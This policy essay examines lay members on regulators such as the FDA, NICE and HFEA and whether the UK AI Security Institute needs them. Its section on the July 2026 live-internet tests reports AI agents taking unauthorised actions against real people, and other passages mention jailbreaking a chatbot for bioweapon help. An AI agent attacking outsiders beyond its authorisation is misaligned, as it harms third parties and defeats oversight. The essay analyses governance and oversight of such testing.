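Sociologists of science have argued for decades about how far lay knowledge should count. Their most famous example is from Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down onto the hills there, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, because scientists had studied caesium in clay soils, which lock it up. But the hills have acid peat, where the grass kept absorbing the caesium, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

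Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers, described a trial in which scientists fenced sheep into plots to see whether a clay mineral spread on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a limited conclusion from this in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk seriously with people in the field without being able to do their work. The farmers had contributory expertise about sheep and hills, so Collins and Evans called them experts without certificates rather than lay people. They argued that anyone may take part in the political side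 of decisions about technology, but only people with real expertise, certified or not, should settle the technical side.

Wynne replied in 2003 that this takes for granted what the question is. Experts often decide that an issue is about something like the probability of a particular harm, when the public may be asking whether anyone needs the technology or whether the institutions in charge are trustworthy. If only experts may say which questions are technical, they can exclude these concerns before the discussion starts.

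The two positions imply different jobs for a lay member. An FDA committee may vote separately on whether a drug works, whether it is safe and whether the evidence justifies approval. Collins and Evans would give an ordinary consumer representative no special claim to vote on whether the drug works, but a good claim to vote on whether its benefits are worth the risks. On Wynne's view, the vote comes rather late, because FDA staff write the questions before the meeting, without a lay member having to be present. The wording matters, since Zuckerman found that committee members sometimes wanted to reword a question so that they could vote yes in good conscience.

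Collins and Evans have the better argument on narrow questions, since a bus driver's opinion of a drug's effect on survival adds nothing to a competent statistical analysis. But their rule would also silence many professional members. A doctor on the FDA's arthritis committee admitted ignorance of most statistical issues and said that "in my ignorance I can be very impressed with the data". *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany* quotes a member of a committee covering both human and animal medicines who had no idea how to vote on drugs for snakes or fish. Members of that committee wanted to hear from consumers but thought the science would be too difficult for a consumer representative.

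Wynne is right that someone from outside the field should see the questions before they are finalized, but that doesn't show that the outsider should vote on every answer.

The Cumbrian case also shows that lay seats can't easily provide both practical knowledge and freedom from self-interest. The farmers knew so much because they worked in the regulated activity. A farm regulator with a strict exclusion test would bar them to prevent self-interest, and would lose their knowledge.

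### Lay members represent the public

1. Some decisions depend on how much people value such things as a longer life, a lower risk or privacy.
2. Experts have no special authority over these values, so the decisions should follow the public's values.
3. Lay members hold roughly the same mix of values as the public, or can report it accurately.

NICE accepted the first two points early on. It acknowledged that it and its committees had "no particular legitimacy to determine the social values" of the people the NHS serves, according to *NICE and Fair?*. The third point fails for ordinary lay members, because a handful of appointees can't represent a population. If one person in ten held a certain view and a minister picked four lay members at random, there would be a 66% chance that none of them held it. With 30 people chosen at random, the chance would fall to 4%. Ministers also tend to pick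 senior professionals rather than choosing at random.

NICE separated the two jobs. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 people, selected to resemble the population, and consulted it from time to time on general moral questions. The council never judged individual drugs. Its discussions helped shape a 2005 document of 13 principles on which value judgements NICE's committees should make and which they should avoid.

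The council was a better sample of the public, but it had little power. In 2006 most of its members thought NICE should sometimes make exceptions for people in immediate danger of dying, but NICE declined to adopt such a rule in its 2008 guidance. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence that the council had met since 2015. In December 2020 NICE proposed replacing it with NICE Listens, which would consult the public when a difficult question came up. NICE has also described a public dialogue on how to choose its topics, in which lay members and patient representatives sat on the oversight group and helped check how others consulted the public.

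Lenhart answers the problem of numbers by arguing that FDA patient representatives often belong to online communities and bring other patients' experience. This works where an organised community exists, though the people who run patient groups tend to be unusually active and well informed. It works less well for the general public. Public interest groups told the FDA that many consumer seats were vacant or held by people with ties to academia, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's trade report *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*.

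A different defence compares lay members to jurors. *Patient and public involvement* describes the main reason for involving the general public as bringing impartiality to debates dominated by people with vested interests. Twelve jurors aren't a reliable sample of the country, but their verdict has authority because they have no stake in it. This is a good defence of lay seats, but it relies on lay members being independent rather than representing the public. It doesn't work for patient seats, because patients do have a stake.

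### Lay members make decisions more trusted

1. The public knows, or would find out, that lay people sit on the body.
2. Knowing this makes people trust its decisions more.
3. The trust survives decisions that people dislike.

Hardly anyone could name a member of the HFEA or an FDA drug committee, so the first premise is doubtful in ordinary times. Lay seats probably matter more during a scandal, when reporters look up who was responsible.

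Survey experiments have tested the other two premises for other kinds of panel. Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo (2019) had Americans read about a legislative committee that was either all male or half female. People thought the process was fairer when half the members were women, and they saw a decision against women's interests as more legitimate. In a Norwegian experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and Yvette Peters (2018), people were more willing to accept a decision if the group making it was like themselves or was made up of experts.

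The Norwegian result suggests that a mixed panel could gain trust from both sources. But neither experiment involved lay members of a regulator, and people reading about an imaginary committee have nothing at stake. The poll on lay chairs for lawyers' regulators asked about real bodies and found no overall gain in confidence. Lenhart expects representatives of affected people to make the public trust AI systems more, but she does not test this.

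The American experiment also gives critics their best argument. If a balanced panel makes an unwelcome decision look more legitimate, a regulator can use lay seats to gain trust without giving lay members any influence. Hashem and colleagues found something like this at NICE. In a closed session, a chair who didn't think a drug was innovative still felt the need to mention a charity's opposite view, because the committee didn't want to be accused of ignoring the patients. One patient expert said of a second meeting that she hadn't felt she needed to be there.

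Defenders can answer that a lay member who feels ignored can punish the body by voting against the decision or resigning in public, as far as confidentiality allows, whereas a witness who feels ignored just isn't invited back. This also gives the public a reason to trust a body more if its lay members sometimes disagree openly than if they never do.

| Claim | What supports it | How strong | What is missing |
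|---|---|---|---|
| Lay members check professional self-interest | Some evidence that financial ties affect experts' votes; exclusion tests keep out people with careers in the field | Moderate as an argument, weak on results: consumer representatives voted like doctors | Comparisons of decisions before and after a body gains a lay majority; vote records by type of member |
| Lay members bring knowledge the experts lack | NICE interviews; accounts from FDA staff; the Cumbrian farmers | Strong for people with direct experience, weak for general lay members | Tests of whether standing lay members raise points that witnesses and experts miss |
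| Lay members represent the public | NICE's experience with a larger, representative council | Very weak for a few appointees, better for large groups chosen to resemble the population | Comparisons of lay members' views with those of the public |
| Lay members make decisions more trusted | Survey experiments on women's and ordinary people's presence on panels | Weak to moderate, and all indirect | Experiments on real regulators, including unpopular decisions and cases in which lay members dissent |

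## What AI safety institutes decide, and who sits over them

An FDA advisory committee votes on whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. The UK's AI Security Institute takes no such vote on AI models, but its staff choose what to test for, how to test and whom to tell. Whether a lay member would be useful there depends on how much of this work is purely technical and who already oversees it.

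### The British institute and its advisers

No Act of Parliament created the institute. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it grew out of a 2023 meeting between then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of the leading AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ministers set up a taskforce that year and later turned it into the institute.

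No statute prevents ministers from reshaping the institute whenever they like. In February 2025 they narrowed its work by press release. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its parent department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the Cabinet Office would take over the institute. By contrast, governments that wanted to merge or split up the HFEA never succeeded.

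In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Jobsgopublic advertisement for its director puts total staff at about 200 and describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders. The October 2026 budget added £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

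Most of the people at the top come from government, the AI industry or research:

- **Director:** Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and former government adviser on AI, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His predecessor went back to GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.
- **Chief technology officer:** Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, also advised the previous Prime Minister on AI.
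- **Chair:** Ian Hogarth is a technology investor. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gave his term as ending in December 2025, but Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* still called him chair in July 2026.

Hogarth must declare his private interests, but no exclusion test applies to his post. A rule like the HFEA's, which bars funders of embryo research from chairing it, would probably exclude an investor with his background.

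The institute inherited the taskforce's external advisory board. GovConExec's *Academic, Industry Experts Join UK AI Taskforce Advisory Board* names the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ among the 2023 appointees. Another appointee was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who then chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Although she would count as a professional at the General Medical Council, she was a lay person on AI.

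The institute has therefore had at least one adviser from outside government, industry and AI research, but no rule reserves a place for such a person. The board only advises, and in 2026 the institute described it as made up of leaders in national security and machine learning.

Ministers hold the real authority over the institute. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Parliament can ask questions, and in 2025 the technology secretary, Kyle, promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses informed.

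Ministers arguably already act as lay members for big decisions, because they are elected, most have never worked in AI, and they answer to Parliament. But a Cabinet committee won't read the plan for a single test. Ministers also have other aims for AI. The 2025 press release that announced the narrowing of the institute's work also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow.

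### The American centre and other designs

The US Commerce Department set up its centre in November 2023, also without a statute of its own. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so it answers to the Commerce Secretary. It is much smaller than the British institute, with about $10 million for 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In 2024 more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups joined a consortium to support its work. Consumer and campaign groups could contribute through the consortium, but it gave them no authority over the centre.

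Other countries have built their institutes differently, and a lay member would need a different kind of seat in each. France created its institute in 2025 as a network of existing agencies for cybersecurity, computing research, measurement and digital regulation, without forming a new legal body. Government officials steer it. Singapore's institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, under the university's governance. South Korea placed its institute inside a government-funded research organisation in 2024, and a law that took effect in January 2026 now provides for it. Of these three, only South Korea has a statute that legislators could amend to add a lay seat.

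Governments don't seem to treat public membership as a gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Its definition of readiness covers law, institutions, standards, testing, compliance, incident reporting, training and international cooperation, but not public participation. Zeng's organisation, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, helped write the report, and most contributors came from companies, universities and research institutes.

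### Seven decisions

An institute that can't forbid anything still makes choices that affect other people. The table sorts seven of these choices by whether people who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about what to do.

| Decision | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to test | Mainly a value judgement | Evidence can show how likely a harm is, but not whether biased answers matter more than help with hacking |
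| How to test | Mainly factual, unless the test could affect outsiders | Testers can check whether a method measures what they want to measure |
| What counts as worrying | Mixed | A test can show how often a model misbehaves, but not how often is too often |
| What to tell the developer | Mainly factual | The developer needs an accurate account of the flaw, and few people would want to hide it |
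| What to publish | Mixed | Experts can judge what would help an attacker, but not how much the public is owed |
| Which research to fund | Mixed | Experts can judge whether a project will work, but not which problem most deserves the money |
| What to advise ministers | Mixed | Forecasts are factual, however uncertain, but recommendations also depend on how much risk is acceptable |

Some of these decisions depend little on new evidence, as the British institute's choice of risks shows. The founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed bias, psychological harm and effects on democracy among what the institute would probably test for. In 2025 the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyber-attacks.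 McKeon (2025) reported in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* that Hogarth said security had been the focus from the start.

The narrower focus may well be right, since a small institute can't test for everything and other regulators already deal with discrimination. But the department justified it by the government's priorities, not by any finding that bias had become less harmful. An elected minister was a suitable person to make that choice. The institute's staff make many smaller choices of the same kind, such as how much effort to put into testing for persuasion rather than hacking.

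Under the founding paper, the institute's tests would have no pass mark, and it would not declare any system safe. This was meant to keep judgements about acceptable risk out of its work, but staff can't avoid them entirely. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The comparison was factual, but somebody had to decide the difference was worth alarming people about.

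Telling developers about flaws is less controversial. The institute's testers find ways round a model's safeguards and share them with the company, which tries to fix the flaws. If the company doesn't fix a flaw, the institute has to make a harder judgement about whether to warn anyone else.

Advice to ministers combines both kinds of judgement. Writing to Burnham for the institute in November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell said it was highly uncertain how fast AI would progress, and warned that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. A lay member couldn't improve that forecast, but could ask whether the letter made clear which parts were evidence and which were opinion.

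In November 2026, a committee of MPs proposed that ministers decide which risks society should accept, the institute supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This division is sensible, but the institute's role is less neutral than it sounds. Ministers can't weigh a risk that nobody tested for, so the staff who choose the tests influence the decision before ministers see any evidence.

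### The live internet tests of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of how well AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The institute reported that it had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. It counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

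The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Some instructions were also misconfigured, and the institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test live. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

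There was a good reason for the settings, because a test in an artificial environment, with the filters on, may make a dangerous model look harmless, and ministers would then rely on false reassurance. But the more realistic the test, the more it could affect people outside. Deciding how much risk to them a better measurement justifies is a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical choice.

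The institute chose the settings, and its director must ensure that its arrangements for ethics and risk are adequate, so formal responsibility is easy to trace. It is not clear whether anyone outside the testing team weighed that risk to the people at the other end, or whether anyone was asked to speak for them. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, they couldn't refuse to take part. They were more like the neighbours of a gene technology laboratory, for whom American rules reserve two seats on the committee that approves experiments.

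Narayan told The Indian Express that the actions had failed, that the institute had stopped them quickly and that the public couldn't use the versions tested. This reasonably addresses the harm done, but not who had agreed to run the risk.

Nobody without technical training would have spotted the misconfigured instructions. An independent security engineer reading the test plan would probably have done more good than a lay member, who might also have assumed that a government laboratory had thought of everything. But a lay member could have asked who could get hurt and who would be watching without knowing anything about computing, and the second question would have exposed the lack of live monitoring.

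The institute deserves credit for publishing the incident, since fewer than 30% of the countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. On 1 October the institute published an update on changes to the security of its tests. Later that month Narayan promised procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to support the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

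### Persuasion experiments on the public

The AI Security Institute also experiments on people. Its home page features a study in *Science* of how well chatbots persuade, in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with 19 AI models about political issues. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so some participants probably came away with false beliefs.

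A research ethics committee would ask whether the researchers corrected those beliefs afterwards, and whether people understood that a machine would try to change their minds. Lay members are well placed to ask both questions, since members without scientific training already concentrate on consent.

British law requires committee approval for drug trials and some other research, such as studies of people who can't consent for themselves, but not for online experiments on the general public like this one. Universities normally require approval from their own committees, and university researchers worked on the study, so one of those committees probably reviewed it. It is unclear which committee did so and whether it had lay members. The institute's reliance on academic partners may bring in some outside review, but that safeguard would disappear if it ran a similar study alone.

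The American centre faces stricter rules. The Commerce Department has adopted the federal rules on research with human subjects, so a study of this kind would need approval from a review board with a non-scientist and an unaffiliated member, unless it fell under an exemption. The exemptions cover many surveys and harmless behavioural experiments, but the law still requires someone to consider whether a study needs a board's approval.

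### Trade secrets, unreleased models and national security

Much of the institute's material is confidential, for reasons that affect outsiders differently.

Developers share trade secrets with the institute about how they build their models. Competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what the companies can tell one another, and the founding paper expresses the hope that the institute could act as a trusted go-between. A leak to a rival could make every company more guarded.

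The institute tests many unreleased models before the public knows much about them. When Narayan announced in October 2026 that it was testing the latest generation, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute can lose this access. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. The institute therefore has reason to avoid annoying either the companies or Washington, which is awkward when it must decide whether to publish an embarrassing result.

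**National security.** The founding paper argued that only governments can run some tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. In 2026, testers got a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. *The New York Times*, which watched them, agreed not to name the chatbot. Publishing the testers' method would help others repeat it before the developer fixed the flaw.

Such secrecy is mostly justified, but it doesn't cover everything an outsider might want to question. An outsider without security clearance could read the list of risks to test, the rules for using the live internet and the policy on publishing results, because these contain no instructions for making weapons and need not reveal any company's methods. But nobody can judge whether to publish a particular finding without seeing it.

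## The argument from embryo regulation to AI, premise by premise

On 8 January 2026 Baroness Harding, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, suggested that Britain should deal with AI as it had dealt with embryo research. She said the AI Security Institute was doing good work, "but it is scientific work" on what AI models currently do, and nobody there was asking "What should they do?" She wanted the government to consider something like the Warnock committee, with "ethicists, philosophers and social scientists" building first a moral and then a legal framework. The minister who replied, Lord Leong, didn't take up the idea (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

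She tried again on 26 January, asking for "a similar commission to establish the ethical frameworks for superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at everything. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that the institute looked at the science and implications of AI, worked with other research bodies and published its findings. She said this approach was "bearing great fruit". But Baroness Harding had already praised this scientific work, and Baroness Lloyd didn't say who should decide what AI ought to do.

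### Who wants what

Other peers discussed the comparison in a debate three days later, which Parallel Parliament (2026) also reproduces. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who wants an international moratorium on superintelligence, thought Britain could gain the kind of competitive advantage in AI that Warnock's rules had given it in fertility research. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it.

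Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, backed an ethics commission and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, could run it. He wanted it to consult experts including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. All four made their names in AI, and the last two run AI companies. Consulting them would be an odd way to copy a committee on which most members came from outside the field.

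The idea dates back to at least 2016, when Geoff Mulgan, then head of the innovation foundation Nesta, proposed a commission that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" machine intelligence, partly on the model of fertility regulation. When Theresa May announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation two years later, Nesta welcomed it as similar to his plan, but ministers never gave the centre powers of inspection.

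Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, makes the comparison at greater length in her book *AI Needs You*, which draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the internet. According to the Morning Star's review, she credits the Warnock committee with taking IVF out of party politics in Britain, while American politicians still fight over it. She told TIME that AI is "too important just to be left to the AI community alone". In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her summary of the book, she wants as many people as possible to get involved but doesn't propose a body for them to sit on. The Morning Star's reviewer complained that her "we" meant official society and that she never mentioned the labour movement.

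Campaigners for a public voice usually want more than a committee seat. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event where 99 people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public discussed AI policy, and whose report recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, wants the public to set values and priorities for experts to carry out, and suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council". In the United States, The New Atlantis' *A President’s Council on Artificial Intelligence* proposes an advisory council.

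None of these people asks for lay seats on an AI safety institute. The argument for such seats combines Baroness Harding's complaint about the institute with Verity Harding's objection to leaving AI to specialists, then adds a remedy that neither of them proposes. It has five premises:

1. Lay seats helped embryo regulation to succeed.
2. AI bodies make value judgements of the same kind.
3. Lay people can follow the material well enough to help.
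4. AI experts have interests that need checking.
5. Ministers and Parliament don't already supply the check.

### What made embryo regulation work

The HFEA's reserved lay seats can't have produced the settlement, because they were created as part of it. The Warnock committee, which had no rule reserving seats for lay members, chose the 14-day limit, and Parliament enacted it before the HFEA had met.

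In an interview at the age of 94, Warnock called the limit "the only reason" her report got through Parliament, according to BioEdge's *Warnock reminisces about her famous report on embryo experimentation*. Other things helped too. Doctors and lawyers had been discussing regulation for at least a decade before her committee met, according to *Infertility*, a chapter of her biography. By the time MPs voted, the public debate had moved on to using IVF to screen embryos for genetic disease, as the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab* recounts, and MPs had a simple choice between a ban and research within limits. Warnock also spent the years between the report and the Act arguing for it in Parliament and explaining IVF in the popular press, according to the Progress Educational Trust.

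The Trust also credits a scientist, Anne McLaren, who was the biologist on Warnock's committee. She later joined the HFEA as a professional member and wrote its work on therapeutic cloning, which persuaded the government that such research was worthwhile as long as it banned the cloning of people. The HFEA already had a lay majority by then.

The table sets out the conditions that embryo regulation enjoyed and the nearest equivalents for advanced AI in Britain in late 2026.

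| Embryo regulation | Advanced AI |
|---|---|
| An Act that created the regulator | An institute that ministers can reshape without an Act |
| A licence before work starts | Voluntary testing agreements |
| 134 licensed centres, all under UK law | A few leading developers, most with American or Chinese owners |
| One limit on research that an inspector can check against a calendar | No agreed limit on what a model may be able to do |
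| A lay majority and a lay chair, by law | No reserved lay seats |

Only the last row concerns lay members, and copying it alone would probably not reproduce the success of embryo regulation. Sarah Devaney, a law professor who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group on the 14-day rule, also emphasises the form of the rules, arguing in *Regulate to Innovate* (2026) that the way a sector is regulated has an enormous influence on how it behaves.

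Defenders of lay seats can reply that the rule was part of the bargain. MPs voted for a regulator that no doctor could chair, and some of them may have found the research easier to accept for that reason. This is plausible, and Warnock's committee hoped for it, but nobody cited here has shown that votes depended on it. The American comparison doesn't help much. The United States had no national licensing body for IVF and no such limit in law, and because it lacked everything in the left-hand column, it can't show which row mattered.

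Baroness Harding also drew a lesson about timing. She said that Warnock proposed the 14-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. She understated this, since Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported in 1971 that they had grown embryos to a stage that takes about five days. But nobody was close to 14 days, so the limit did not restrict research at first. AI regulators could likewise set limits before companies reach them, but a committee of experts could do that as well as a lay one.

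The first premise is therefore weak. The lay majority may have helped the settlement last, but the statute, the licence and the limit explain most of its success.

### Moral questions and forecasts

People who opposed embryo research in the 1980s mostly objected to what it did to the embryo, and no experiment could settle whether they were right. The disagreement over advanced AI is largely about what will happen. Lord Tarassenko described the range of expert opinion, from Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, to LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off and doubts that today's language models will lead to it. If someone proved that a model would escape human control, hardly anyone would want to release it. On this view, lay members would mostly be voting on forecasts, which they are worst at.

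But people can agree on a forecast and still disagree about what to do. In the same debate Lord Strasburger, who wanted a moratorium, mentioned estimates that put the risk of an existential catastrophe between 5% and 20%, and said that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation. Lord Markham accepted that well-informed people talked of a risk of about 10%, yet he opposed a unilateral halt because he was more worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get there first. Lord Patel warned about the medical research that a halt would delay. Part of this dispute is about facts, such as whether al-Qaeda could build such a system at all, but how much danger to accept in exchange for new medicines is a question of values.

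In her later work *The Regulation of Technology*, Warnock asked whether some research has consequences so dangerous that nobody should pursue it. That question fits AI much better than the question of when an embryo acquires moral status.

A bigger difference is that harm from AI can cross borders. An embryo kept for 20 days in a foreign laboratory harms no one in Britain, so Parliament could set a rule for Britain and leave other countries to set their own. A dangerous AI model from California or Hangzhou could be used against British hospitals the day after its release. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer, argued that regulation would have to be global because AI research can happen almost anywhere, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review* of *AI Needs You* adds that companies, not states, are driving AI, which makes the lessons of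 the 1967 treaty on outer space harder to apply.

Lord Hunt would answer that national rules can spread, since Warnock's limit helped to set a standard abroad. But the spread took years, and the countries that adopted the limit gave up little, because none of their scientists could reach it.

These differences are a strong argument against a British HFEA for AI, whose licences would apply to foreign developers only if they wanted to do business in Britain. They are a weaker argument against a lay seat on the institute, which doesn't need a foreign company's permission to decide which harms to study, when to publish or how much risk its own experiments may pose to the public.

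### Whether lay people can follow the material

Ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly. Five members of a public panel that advised a research programme in 2024 and 2025 described the experience in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*. They included a retired librarian who works in a café, a full-time carer and a consultant who designs war games. "We were not technology experts," they wrote. "We're still not." After a year some of them had become more optimistic about AI and others more worried, which suggests that the organisers hadn't simply persuaded them to adopt one view.

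The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a wider review just before the first AI safety summit. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) drew on 30 studies, nine of which gave people time to hear evidence and deliberate. The researchers found that deliberation could produce informed and reasoned views on policy. People also distinguished between uses of AI without much help. In one British survey, nine in ten thought using AI to detect cancer risk was beneficial, while 55% were concerned about virtual healthcare assistants. The researchers warned, though, that tick-box public involvement damages trust.

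Almost all of this concerns AI that people meet in hospitals, schools and benefit offices. The panel's members worried about education and about older people losing human contact. The AI Security Institute works on questions such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Someone with excellent judgement about care robots might not be able to tell a good hacking test from a bad one.

The speed of change makes this worse, because anything technical that a lay member learned in training would soon be out of date. The Cambridge review board of 1976 needed five months to learn about gene splicing, but the bacteria did not become more capable during that time. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd said that the institute had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the previous 18 months.

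Lay members also might not be able to see the material. The institute shares its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office and national security agencies. Rose wants the public to shape AI policy but would leave national security, which covers much of the institute's work, to the experts.

Supporters of lay seats can reply that the librarian wouldn't need to interpret test results. Some of the most useful questions, as with the live internet tests of July 2026, need no knowledge of computing. A member could also ask whether a public summary matches what the staff believe. Staff would first have to explain their plans in ordinary language, which would take some of their time, but they could do it. The common reply that nobody really understands AI systems is weaker. Two peers quoted Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that perhaps 3% of how they work is understood. That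 is a reason to distrust confident experts, but it doesn't make the librarian any better at reading test results.

The need for speed is an even stronger argument against the one-off commission that Baroness Harding wanted. Warnock's committee took two years to report, and Parliament took six more to legislate. At that pace, a commission set up in January 2026 would report in 2028, and Parliament would legislate in 2034. Lord Fairfax, who opened the 8 January debate, feared that the government had only about five years to act, and Baroness Cass thought it might have less.

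A commission with a narrower subject could work faster. One is already looking only at the regulation of AI in healthcare, and it stresses that safety depends on how a hospital uses a model as well as on the model itself (ai@cam, 2026). For advanced models in general, a standing member has an advantage over a commission because the member can ask about next month's test while the commission is still taking evidence.

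### The interests of AI experts

Aaronson and Moreno (2025) point out in *Lost in Translation* that governments regulating AI tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who developed it or invested in it. Many of these people work for the big suppliers or have links to them, so they have a direct interest in the rules. It is hard to find anyone else, as advocates of the comparison with embryo regulation illustrate. Verity Harding used to work for Google DeepMind, and half of the experts on Lord Tarassenko's list run AI companies.

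However, many of the loudest calls for restraint on AI come from people in the field, whereas the doctors on the old General Medical Council had a reputation for going easy on their colleagues. Hinton has spent his retirement warning about AI, and in January 2026 Hassabis said that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Lord Browne, a Labour peer, told the Lords that many of those developing AI had repeatedly asked for tighter controls. A lay member who joined the institute to make its scientists more cautious could find that they were already more worried than he was.

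This is easy to overstate. Nobody expects the world to meet Hassabis's condition soon, and a company can sincerely want regulation while fighting hard over an embarrassing finding about its own product. Experts who disagree about the danger may still share assumptions about which dangers deserve attention. For example, Field Reid and colleagues suggest that policymakers' focus on national security may not match the public's main concerns.

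A more serious difficulty is that the obvious remedy for a conflict of interest is a different expert. An academic with no industry money could both resist a company's pressure and understand the test results, while a lay member could do only the first. But such academics are scarce. Companies have the best computers, pay the highest salaries and control access to the newest models, so researchers who want to study those models often need their cooperation. This scarcity makes lay members more useful. It is also a reason not to apply an exclusion test like the HFEA's to everyone at the institute, which would struggle to hire if it turned away anybody who had ever worked for a developer. Applying the test only to two or three lay seats would not reduce its expertise.

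Lay members can come to depend on others for technical judgements too, as the Lords' debates show. Lord Hunt, Lord Fairfax and Baroness Foster all thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. Baroness Ritchie said she understood from its briefings that no technical way of controlling such systems was in sight. She may well be right, but she was relying on a campaign group because she had no easy way to judge the question herself. A lay member of the institute would get most of his briefings from its staff, the people he was supposed to question.

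### Ministers, MPs and existing regulators

Parliament already scrutinises the government on AI. Peers questioned it about advanced AI three times in January 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Narayan, the AI minister, answered questions from a committee of MPs and peers on 25 February. Voters can remove the MPs, whereas a lay member would probably be appointed by the ministers who run the institute. In embryo research, too, Parliament made the biggest moral decisions and left the HFEA to apply them.

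The government also argues that other regulators already do the job. Lord Leong told peers that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and that a single Bill covering everything would be very difficult (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, took a similar line on 4 June. He wants existing regulators to apply common principles and opposes a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This approach brings in some lay members automatically. The lay-led HFEA, for example, would deal with software that helps clinics choose embryos.

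Lord Clement-Jones asked Lord Leong whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Lord Leong said the government was still working out which level to regulate. The institute exists largely to study the general-purpose models that fall outside the existing regulators' remits, so those regulators' lay members can't act as a check on its work.

Ministers also want things from the companies. In July 2026 the government was planning what it called a regulation for growth Bill, according to Westminster Brief, and in January Lord Leong conceded that American firms were the main source of the most advanced models. The government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere partly to secure access to their models. A minister in that position can decide reasonably whether to embarrass one of these companies, but he is not disinterested. Parliament is more independent, but it usually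 hears about the institute's choices after the institute has made them.

Evidence from abroad suggests that public consultation doesn't fill the gap either. Aaronson and Moreno studied three official requests for comments on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, more than half of them from academics in Colombia's case. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials in any of the three countries had responded to the comments.

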